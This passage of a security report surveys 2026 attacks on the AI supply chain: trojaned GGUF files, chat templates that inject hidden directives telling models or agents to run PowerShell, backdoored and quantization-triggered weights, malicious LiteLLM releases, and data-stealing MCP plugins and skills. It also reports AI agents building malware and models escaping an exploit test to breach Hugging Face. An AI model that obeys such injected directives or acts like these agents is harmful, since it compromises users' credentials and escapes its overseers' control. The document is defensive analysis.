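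The trojan could go unnoticed because programs such as LM Studio read only the tensor positions listed in a GGUF file's header and ignore anything after the last tensor, so the model still worked normally. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise a Windows program.

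Antivirus engines and pickle scanners flagged neither file. Hugging Face's own virus scan may never have examined them, because it covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the two models had 9 billion parameters, which would take up 4.5 GB even at 4 bits per parameter.

Loading the file did not start the trojan, and nothing else did for the first few days. Both models had clean chat templates until 26 November, when the account replaced them twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates added a hidden message in French instructing the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who pasted that line into PowerShell would extract the trojan from the model file and run it. The first version of the line looked for the model in one fixed place in the Downloads folder, and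 the second searched all the user's folders.

Many people won't fall for an attack that requires them to copy an unexplained command, but those who do lose a lot. Ollie steals passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, although it can't read entries protected by Chrome's newer app-bound encryption. It also records keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. A scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes, and killing its process crashes Windows. If it infected the laptop of a developer at the hospital's vendor, the saved passwords could well include one that gives access to patient data.

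The second account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. On 21 and 22 November it published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, advertised to people who work in security. When the user's latest message contained a common phrase such as "What is", the template added a fake system directive instructing any agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script from a hacked website and run it in a hidden window.

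This time the attack did not require anyone to copy a command, but it still depended on the model following the directive and the agent having permission to carry it out. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Fogel and colleagues, whom Düzgün cites, had already tested the approach in the laboratory earlier in 2026, using poisoned templates on 18 models and four programs for running them. They had also hijacked agents' tool calls.

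A template could do damage in the note-drafting tool without PowerShell or an agent. A hidden instruction to leave allergies out of drafts would be enough, and the model's weights would still match the original developer's exactly. Neither account tried anything like this.

The evidence doesn't support the figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's report. As KIberblick notes, Düzgün writes in the report that the number of downloads is not the number of people affected, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and any copy downloaded before 26 November contains the trojan but not the template that triggers it. The other 482 downloads were of timdedid's models, which can't do anything on a computer without an agent.

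The download counters kept rising until Hugging Face disabled the repositories, and Faisal reports a total of 2,807 on 28 November. A day later, KIberblick found one of timdedid's models still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models, with 173 downloads. The journalists could identify the file without downloading it because Ollama publishes each file's SHA-256 hash, and this one matched the malicious file's.

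### Fake models that were only programs

In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security uncovered a campaign that depended on `trust_remote_code`. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that the attacker had published 31 repositories through seven accounts since September. The repositories imitated small Qwen2 models that developers use for testing, and the attacker targeted owners of servers with graphics cards. The most popular fake contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed any rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

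Pluto's researchers found the campaign's first wave through backup files that the attacker had mistakenly left in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A later version of the malware could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many companies run models, and take over the server underneath. This is a risk for a vendor that relies on containers to separate an untrusted model from its other systems.

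The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them for the most popular fake. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. Mining pays little, and some owners stopped it quickly. For example, nine machines that seemed to belong to one cluster began mining together and stopped after about six minutes. Even so, the small sum suggests that most downloads never led to a working miner. Antipov reports that deleting the miner may leave a backdoor, so owners should replace every credential that the server could reach.

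On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog described another case, which involved 13 repositories and apparently no victims. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the malicious models. The person directing it remains unidentified. The first fake used the name of a tuned Llama 3.2 model and combined the routes described above, with Python files for `trust_remote_code`, two malicious pickle files and a chat template designed to escape its sandbox.

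The code collected passwords and keys from the server's settings, along with the token that gives a program access to Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Limiting model servers to connections with Hugging Face would not have stopped this, since the stolen data went to the permitted address. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

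Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own operator's machine, and the code published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key and a database password. Five hours later the account returned under a new name with another fake model. This one had no weights, and therefore no pickle files for a scanner to find, and its Hugging Face page showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no data stolen from anyone other than the operator.

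Some attackers simply ask the user to run a program. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with a nearly identical description page. The repository included a script that downloaded password-stealing software to Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so a high count is no reason for a hospital supplier to choose a model.

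### What a one-day scan misses

Five repositories out of 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. This low rate covers only the repositories online on a single day and the kinds of attack that Düzgün looked for.

The scan's date greatly affected its results, because Hugging Face had removed JFrog's 13 repositories two days earlier and had already taken down the most popular of the fake Qwen2 models. A scan on 25 November would have passed both Mir2k models as clean if it checked only chat templates, but would have caught them if it also looked for extra bytes, as Düzgün's tool gguf-radar does by comparing the end of the last tensor with the end of the file. If a company checks a model only once, when downloading it, and later updates to a newer version, attackers can defeat the check by activating the model days after uploading it.

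The scan could also recognise only some kinds of attack. Hidden instructions and extra bytes are visible without running the model, but a backdoor in the weights is not. Düzgün parsed 572,184 chat templates, so more than four fifths of the repositories contributed no template. The scan left out private repositories and other hubs.

Other scanners report very different numbers. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. In 2024, JFrog counted roughly 100 models that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024).

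| Who counted | What they examined | What they found | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malspark, as Düzgün reports | 3,273,389 public repositories on 26 November 2026 | 5 repositories | GGUF files with a hidden program or malicious template |
| Protect AI, as The Next Web reports | More than 4 million models, by May 2026 | 51,700 models | Anything unsafe or suspicious |
| Pluto Security, as Antipov reports | One campaign, from September 2026 | 31 repositories | Fakes linked to one attacker |
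| JFrog, as l33tdawg reports | Models on the hub, by March 2024 | About 100 models | Hidden actions on loading, mostly harmless tests |

Protect AI flagged about 1.3% of the models it scanned, more than 8,000 times malspark's rate. Most of the gap must come from what each one counts. A scanner that warns about every risky function in a pickle file will flag many models whose publishers meant no harm, while Düzgün listed only files that were clearly attacks. Protect AI's figure is far too high to use as an estimate of how many models on the hub are malicious, and malspark's is only a minimum for two techniques.

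Scanners also miss some of the malicious code they are meant to detect. Hugging Face's Picklescan marks a pickle file as unsafe if it calls a function on a list of dangerous ones. According to ReversingLabs, researchers at Checkmarx found functions outside the list that could also run code. Picklescan also could not properly scan damaged files. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so malicious code near the beginning of such a file runs before Python reaches the damaged part and stops. When researchers found two malicious models of this kind, two other scanners on the hub had found no problem with the file examined, heise reports.

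When the fake Qwen2 model from March 2026 was discovered, every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet examined it. In the campaign that Pluto uncovered, the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog searched for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the attacker used ordinary Python files. Judging whether a new Python program is harmful is much harder than recognising a dangerous file format, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a repository requiring `trust_remote_code` is safe.

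Since scanning is unreliable, the vendor has to limit what it loads and where. KIberblick advises following the link from the original developer's website, because a famous model's name in a repository's title does not show who published it. It also recommends checking a file, recording its exact version and hash, and giving everyone on the team that same file. A company that checked a Mir2k model's template on 24 November and kept using that version would have avoided the later change, but its copy would still have contained the trojan.

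For GGUF files, the vendor can also use a chat template it has read instead of the one in the file. It can also open unfamiliar models on a machine that has no credentials or patient data. This last measure gives the most protection because it works against attacks that nobody has described yet, but it covers only the first test, and the model eventually goes into the real tool.

### Changed behaviour without any code

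A safetensors file free of malicious code can still contain a model that someone has altered to misbehave. In October 2026 ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* demonstrated this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when a trigger phrase appeared, the model used the agent to send out the project's credentials. The file itself ran no code, but the altered weights determined the actions that the agent carried out.

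Abliteration removes a model's ability to refuse requests. Researchers find a direction *r* in the model's activations that is associated with refusing, then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations in that direction. If *r* has length 1, a common form of the edit replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*. The edit takes little compute and does not plant a backdoor. But someone editing billions of weights can make other changes at the same time, and a downloader who expects the file to differ from the original cannot use the original's hash to check it.

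Models edited to remove refusals are common on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 there in July 2026 with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". All five repositories in the malspark case were advertised as containing such models. A hospital supplier may legitimately want one, for example because the standard model refuses questions about overdoses, but it would then have to trust whoever edited the model as well as the original developer.

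ProjectDiscovery gives the same warning about merged adapters. An adapter kept in its own file can at least be traced, because the base model still matches its published hash. Once someone merges it by adding *BA* to *W* and saving the result, only the combined weights remain. In the fine-tuning experiments described in the previous section, a few dozen poisoned examples were sometimes enough to create a backdoor.

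Activation-steering add-ons are smaller still. As a model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Steering adds a fixed list *v* to the activations *h*, giving *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Developers often find *v* by subtracting the activations for one kind of text from those for another, such as cautious and confident answers. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, *v* has 4,096 numbers, a sixteenth as many as the adapter for a single table in the earlier example. It takes up about 8 KB and leaves the base weights unchanged. An attacker could advertise a vector as a way to get shorter notes when it also makes the model less likely to mention uncertainty. Because a fixed vector acts on every request, testers are more likely to notice it than a backdoor that acts only on a trigger.

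Even a model with its original weights may behave differently after compression. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.4. An attacker can start with a malicious model and adjust its full-precision weights within these rounding ranges until the model behaves well, and quantizing it then restores the malicious version.

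GGUF's methods are more complicated than this simple rounding, and earlier attacks did not work on them. *Mind the Gap* presents the first attack that does, tested on three popular language models and nine GGUF quantization types. A vendor that distrusts other people's GGUF files might download the full-precision model, test it, and then activate the hidden behaviour by quantizing the model on its own computer. Testing therefore has to cover the exact file that the hospital will run.

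File scanners cannot reliably detect any of these changes, and a matching hash or valid signature does not rule them out. The remaining defences are choosing publishers carefully and restricting what a model can do with the systems around it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

All these attackers uploaded files to the hub, as any member of the public can. Someone who broke into Hugging Face itself might alter models that people already trust, and in July 2026 an intruder got into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that the attack grew out of an internal OpenAI test of models' ability to exploit software flaws, and that the models, which had no direct internet access, got out of the test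 environment through an unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. Hugging Face says they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for its services. Elastic, citing the company's later findings, reports that the only customer content they accessed was solutions to security challenges in five datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had changed public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications it hosts for users. Customers can partly check the company's assessment. A vendor that recorded a model's hash before July can download the file again and compare the hashes.

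## Malicious releases of the LiteLLM software package in 2026

Even a vendor that checks its model files carefully needs software to send requests to the model. In 2026, attackers twice released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for sending these requests. In March, they used stolen access to upload the malware to PyPI. In October, they got LiteLLM's official release system to build, sign and publish it.

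LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 AI services in one format, so a developer can switch providers without rewriting the program. Many companies also run it as a gateway, a server that takes requests from all their applications, passes them to AI providers and tracks the spending. Park (2026) points out in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* that the gateway stores the providers' keys in its database. An intruder on the server can therefore get the keys to every AI account behind it. The server also needs a database password, and it often has access to the company's cloud account.

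PyPI's *Incident Report* estimates that people and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week. Some install it indirectly, as a dependency of other AI packages such as DSPy and CrewAI, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

### March: from a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests each new version and prepares it for release.

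SOCRadar dates the first step to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow (a set of commands that GitHub runs automatically) in Trivy's GitHub repository. The workflow ran with privileged access when an outsider proposed a change to the code, and the agent used it to steal a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so someone with an old token may have been able to see the new ones.

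On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to a particular state of the code, and the code's owner can change where it points. Projects set up to download an old version that their developers trusted therefore received the attackers' code.

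Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, give three causes for the incident in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). The release pipeline did not specify a version of the Trivy scanner, all its steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing releases were stored there permanently as environment variables, which are settings that programs in the environment can read. Trivy therefore had access to the publishing token, although it only needed to inspect the code.

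The security company CloudSEK says that LiteLLM's own build pipeline produced and published the malicious versions, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker seems to have bypassed the pipeline and uploaded them directly. PyPI also attributes the releases to an exposed token. A direct upload is more likely, because LiteLLM and PyPI could examine their own systems and LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main code base.

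Version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, which Python automatically processes whenever it starts, so the malware ran with every Python program on the machine, even those that did not use LiteLLM.

The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and the SSH keys people use to log in to servers, then sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. SOCRadar reports that if the upload failed, the malware created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen data there. It also installed a program that kept checking for further code to run. Engineers discovered the attack when they traced machine crashes to LiteLLM. A bug had made the malware start so many processes that the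 machines crashed.

### How many installs the March attack reached

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. The first malware report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine began 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload.

PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned, meaning that they fetched the newest version instead of a specific one. LiteLLM's 15 to 20 million installs a week amount to about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. At PyPI's figure of 1,700 a minute, there would be 258,400 installs in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. Using 15 million and 20 million installs a week instead gives about 53% and 39%.

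This assumes that traffic during the attack matched the weekly average. The attack fell on a Tuesday, so if people install more packages on working days, the unpinned share was lower. The number of infected machines is also unknown, because an automated system can download the same package many times a day.

LiteLLM gives a much shorter window of about 40 minutes, which CloudSEK and SOCRadar repeat. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says the versions were available for at least two hours. PyPI, which runs the registry, counted more downloads than could have happened in 40 minutes. Even at 2,000 installs a minute, all versions of LiteLLM together would have reached only 80,000. LiteLLM told users to check everything installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. A hospital supplier that searched only 40 minutes of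 its logs could easily have missed an infection.

In August, CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 companies and about 434,000 build pipelines as exposed. It calls these figures "reconstructed exposure" and warns that they do not prove attackers compromised every company or stole every credential. The data came through its intelligence sources and also cover TeamPCP's attacks on two security tools, Trivy and KICS.

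SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisation records from this material and found that 2,085 (95%) included data collected before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious Trivy version. Only about 100 of these organisations first appeared on the day of the LiteLLM releases, so most of the 2,500 were probably exposed through Trivy. But the data come from build pipelines and may leave out developers' laptops and running gateways that installed LiteLLM.

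The figure of 434,000 is also uncertain. SOCRadar describes it as a count of captured files, and one pipeline can produce many files. Volkswagen's entry, for example, lists 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets.

Some of the stolen credentials led to further attacks. According to SOCRadar, the EU's cybersecurity team, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that intruders got into a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage and took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. Australian police have since charged two men as alleged members of the group (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

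### October: the official pipeline publishes malware

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system within a week of the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes separate environments for security scans and tests, and a separate repository for releases. LiteLLM also stopped using permanent credentials to publish on PyPI and began signing its Docker images. A Docker image packages a program with everything it needs to run in a container.

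The October attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool whose AI agents proposed changes to code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that LiteLLM soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Overwriting a file on GitHub doesn't reliably remove the old version, and anyone who knows that version's identifier may still be able to open it.

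The key still worked on 10 October, 136 days later. An attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token that the agents used to submit changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. It also let the attacker bypass two-factor authentication, because GitHub treats such a token as proof that its holder has already passed that check.

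That evening the attacker added workflows to temporary branches (separate lines of work on the code) and used the workflows to steal two engineers' tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of the workflow runs minutes later.

On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release system take its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a copy whose name differed by one hyphen from the real `BerriAI/litellm`. The attacker couldn't get the change approved under the release repository's strict rules, and then used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

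The release still needed approval, which normally required a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule that week so that it could publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang add that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule. Restoring that rule would therefore not have been enough on its own. The agents needed a token that could only propose changes, which would have prevented the attacker from changing the release system.

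The pipeline published version 1.107.0 on PyPI at 11:39 UTC and the Docker images seven minutes later. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. By 14:20, LiteLLM had removed the images from Docker Hub, the main public registry for them. Early coverage, including KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), repeated LiteLLM's first suspicion that the tokens came from the logs of an exposed server. Jensen and Wang's account replaced that explanation two days after the attack.

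The new malware also ran whenever Python started. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found that it stole browser passwords, tokens for AI tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database, as well as the kinds of credentials stolen in March. A second component checked every hour for a server from which to download more code. The usual command for inspecting or removing a Python package is itself a Python program, so using it could start the malware. LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files before running that command.

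Martin reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. If LiteLLM's traffic had stayed at 1,700 installs a minute, those downloads would be 28% of the installs during those 103 minutes, compared with 46% in March. More users may have started pinning versions, but a change in traffic could also explain the difference.

### Which defences would have worked

The people who install a package are responsible for some of the common defences, and its publisher is responsible for others. The two attacks tested these defences differently because the March attacker bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, while the October attacker used it.

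| Defence | Who applies it | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | User | Blocks the new versions | Blocks the new version on PyPI; Docker users need image hashes |
| Three-day waiting period | User | Blocks both versions | Blocks the new version |
| Short-lived publishing tokens | Publisher | Leave no permanent token to steal | Don't help |
| Attestations | Publisher issues them, user checks them | Could expose a direct upload | Don't help, because the official pipeline made the release |
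| Complete key rotation | Owner of each key | Could have stopped the takeover of Trivy | Would have blocked the attacker's way in |

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package that a program uses, including packages brought in by other packages, and the installer rejects anything else. In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image, which had pinned dependencies, did not contain the malware, while unpinned installs received it. Both attacks used new version numbers, so pinning versions without hashes would also have kept out the malware from PyPI.

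Requesting software by its hash helps when an attacker puts new content behind an old label, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's tags. Docker users had the same problem on 21 October, because labels such as `latest` and `main-stable` normally move to each new release and so pointed to the malicious image. A user who had requested an older image by its hash would have continued to receive the older image.

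A lock file only delays the decision to trust a new version until the file is next updated. If the vendor's automated update had run at noon on 21 October, it could have written the malicious release and its hash into the lock file, and the hash check would then have passed on every later install.

A waiting period before installing new releases covers this gap. PyPI gives the example of an installer that ignores any package less than three days old. Both malicious releases were gone within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. Waiting works only if someone, not necessarily a victim, finds the malware in the meantime. Sonatype says its automated tools blocked the March versions within seconds. Malware that did nothing suspicious for a week would be more likely to stay undetected until the wait ended.

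Waiting also delays security fixes. In June, researchers reported a flaw that let attackers bypass LiteLLM's login and run commands on the server, and three more days without a fix could be dangerous for a gateway that anyone on the internet can reach. PyPI therefore recommends also scanning for known flaws, so that security updates can skip the wait. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already exempt security updates from the wait by default. After the October attack, LiteLLM announced a private registry that will give organisations the most urgent fixes before they become public, because AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw.

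Trusted Publishing replaces the publisher's permanent token with a short-lived one that PyPI issues to an approved workflow in a particular repository. If LiteLLM had used this in March, there would have been no permanent PyPI token for the compromised scanner to steal. The scanner might still have stolen a temporary token during a release, so LiteLLM also needed separate environments. The October attacker did not need to steal a PyPI token, because the approved workflow obtained one and published the malware.

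Trusted Publishing comes with attestations, which are signed statements of which repository and workflow published a file. They let users notice a release that came from somewhere else. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after March, so its users could not have treated a missing attestation as a warning sign at the time. The October release came from the official workflow, and KIberblick notes that its signature and origin looked correct.

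A comparison with the public source code could have exposed the October release. Singh found that the published source archive differed from the nearest public version in five files. Four had a harmless extra line that legitimate releases also contained. The fifth had a line that made the packaging tool include the attacker's folder. An automated comparison would have found that line, but one that raised an alarm for every difference would also have flagged ordinary releases.

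The signatures on the malicious Docker images remain mathematically valid after the attack, so LiteLLM changed its signing key on 23 October. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust a signature from the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0. Anyone who checks the signature but not the publication date could still accept a malicious image.

Key rotation means replacing a credential and making the old one stop working. Aqua left some access open in March, and LiteLLM forgot one key in May. Of the defences in the table, complete rotation is the only one that could have stopped both attacks before anyone published a malicious version of LiteLLM. It's easy to get wrong because a company has to find every copy of the credential and every other credential that an intruder could have reached with it. Jensen and Wang say that after October, LiteLLM began revoking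 every token for all its internal systems and suppliers, whether or not the attacker was known to have taken it.

Users had to do the same, because uninstalling LiteLLM doesn't cancel a stolen password. According to Martin, the October attacker was already trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the release.

### What a health provider could have lost

If the vendor of the note-drafting tool ran the malicious version on its gateway, the attacker would get the gateway's keys for AI services, the password to its database and any cloud credentials available on the server. If the plugin for the patient record ran on the same machine, the attacker could get the plugin's credential too. Browser passwords stolen from a developer's laptop might give access to more systems.

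Most of these thefts would expose patient data only after the attacker used the stolen credentials. A database password could give access to any prompts the vendor had stored, which would contain parts of patients' notes. A cloud credential could give access to backups or other files. The plugin's credential could be the most damaging, since it might give access to the records of every patient at every hospital that used the tool.

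LiteLLM, PyPI and the security companies that analysed the attacks do not report any theft of patient records. Martin writes that by 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to version 1.107.0. CloudSEK's list of potentially exposed companies includes the drug maker Roche, with four secrets, and the medical equipment maker Philips, with five. CloudSEK rates both matches as high confidence, meaning that the captured data probably came from those companies. The ratings do not show that anyone used the secrets, and the data may have been captured in the Trivy attack.

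The October attacker seems to have been looking for free computing power. In LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker searched mainly for tokens to AI services, and the stolen Amazon credentials were tested to see which AI models they could reach. Wiz identified this as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI services on someone else's account at the owner's expense. A hospital couldn't rely on that motive to protect its records, because stolen data can be sold to buyers who may have other aims. After the March attack, SOCRadar found a broker offering the stolen data for sale on Telegram.

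The lack of documented patient losses is also weak evidence that there were none. KIberblick warns that restarting a container or clearing temporary files can erase signs of the October malware. A login with a stolen password may look like ordinary use. An organisation that discovers the intrusion months later might not connect it with a Python package.

### Why disk encryption did not protect the keys

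Disk encryption doesn't protect files from malware on a running server, because the server has already unlocked the disk. The LiteLLM malware could therefore read any file the gateway could read.

A company can also encrypt the provider keys in the gateway's database. But the gateway must decrypt a key before using it, so it needs a decryption key. If the decryption key is stored in an environment variable, the October malware could have taken it too, because it copied the environment variables of every process it could read. Park explains that the malware also used the database address it found in those variables to read the tables of provider keys.

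Encrypted cloud storage has the same weakness. On a cloud server, the malware could request the server's temporary credentials from the provider's internal service. If the server has permission to read encrypted patient files, the storage service decrypts them for anyone who presents those credentials, so the attacker doesn't need the encryption key.

TLS doesn't protect prompts from malicious code in the gateway, because it encrypts them only after the gateway has handed them over for sending. The malware also encrypted the stolen data so that only the attackers' private key could decrypt it. A hospital that had recorded all its network traffic could see that data had left, but couldn't tell which credentials it contained, so it would have to replace all of them.

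Limiting the gateway's connections would have helped more. A gateway needs to reach a few AI providers and its own database, so the vendor can block its other outgoing traffic. That would have stopped both versions of the malware from sending credentials to the lookalike domains. The block would have to include GitHub, where the March malware put data it couldn't send elsewhere and the October malware looked up its server's address. The vendor can also keep the patient-record credential off the gateway, so that malware there can't take it directly.

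## Plugins written to steal data: postmark-mcp and the ClawHub skills

Users give a plugin a credential when they set it up and then send their data through it, so a malicious plugin doesn't have to search each server for credentials, as the malware in LiteLLM did. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use, an email plugin named postmark-mcp. A few months later, attackers put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for an AI agent called OpenClaw.

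### How plugins get installed and what they can reach

An MCP server is an ordinary program that its developer often distributes as a package. Publishing on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, takes only an account and one command, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). People find a server by searching for the service they want to connect, such as their email provider. They install it by adding a command to the settings of their AI application, usually along with a credential for the service. If the command doesn't specify an exact version, a malicious update can arrive without the user doing anything.

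A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The agent first reads a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions only when it needs them, as Liu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). The user installs a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. The skill can then use whatever files, network connections and credentials the agent already has.

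In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skillsmp, in July and August 2026. Half contained evidence that they could run commands on the computer, and 13% contained evidence that they could reach credentials. A skill's developer can list the tools it uses. In at least one major agent, this list removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves all the others available, so it doesn't restrict the skill even though it looks like a permission system. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable settings had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do.

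A malicious skill may do an OpenClaw user a lot of harm. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (Lahiri, 2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source agent that connects to WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services, runs code and keeps its memory between sessions. By default, it also runs every 30 minutes to check for work, so a malicious skill may act when nobody is watching.

### One added line in an email plugin

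Companies use Postmark to send automatic emails such as receipts and password resets. Postmark had put an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. On 15 September 2025, someone else uploaded a copy to npm as postmark-mcp. The code still credited a Postmark developer as the author.

Koi found that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, contained one new line of code that blind-copied emails to an address belonging to the person who had uploaded the package. Neither the other recipients nor the AI model could see this address. The model supplied the recipient, subject and text, the plugin's code added the extra address, and the model then received confirmation that the email had been sent.

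Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour, and its researchers then read the code. The uploader didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but copies already on users' machines kept working as before. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service was unaffected. It told users to remove the plugin, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, also gives 1.0.16 as the version in which the package became malicious.

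Nobody knows how many people used the plugin. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that a fifth were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. The two figures roughly agree because the package was online for only about ten days, although Koi's wording suggests that downloads continued at that rate for much longer. The total also includes clean versions and automated downloads, so Koi's estimate of 300 organisations could easily be too high.

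Version 1.0.18 of the plugin copied only emails sent with one of its two sending tools, although Koi writes that it copied every email. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code in full. The line that copies emails is in the tool for freely written messages but not in the tool for messages based on a saved template. Companies often send password resets from templates, so fewer of those may have leaked than Koi feared.

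Koi and Postmark both describe someone who built trust over 15 versions before attacking, and Koi warns about tools that behave well for months. But in Snyk's timeline, the first version and the malicious one are only two days apart. That is little time to earn trust, although a version number like 1.0.15 might suggest a longer history. The borrowed name probably did more to persuade people.

If the vendor of the note-drafting tool had used this plugin to email visit summaries to patients, the uploader would have received a copy of each email, including attachments. Encryption in transit would not have prevented this, because Postmark's servers delivered the extra copy like any other email.

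### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Around the start of February 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov worked with his own OpenClaw agent and validated each finding himself. Koi (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

The skills in the campaign posed as useful tools, including cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and connectors for Gmail and Google Drive. Another 29 had names identical or close to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped the name of its official tool. The skills' instructions looked professional but required the user to install another program first. Windows users had to download a password-protected ZIP file, which kept antivirus scanners from looking inside. Mac users had to paste a command into the Terminal, which fetched a program from the attackers'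 server.

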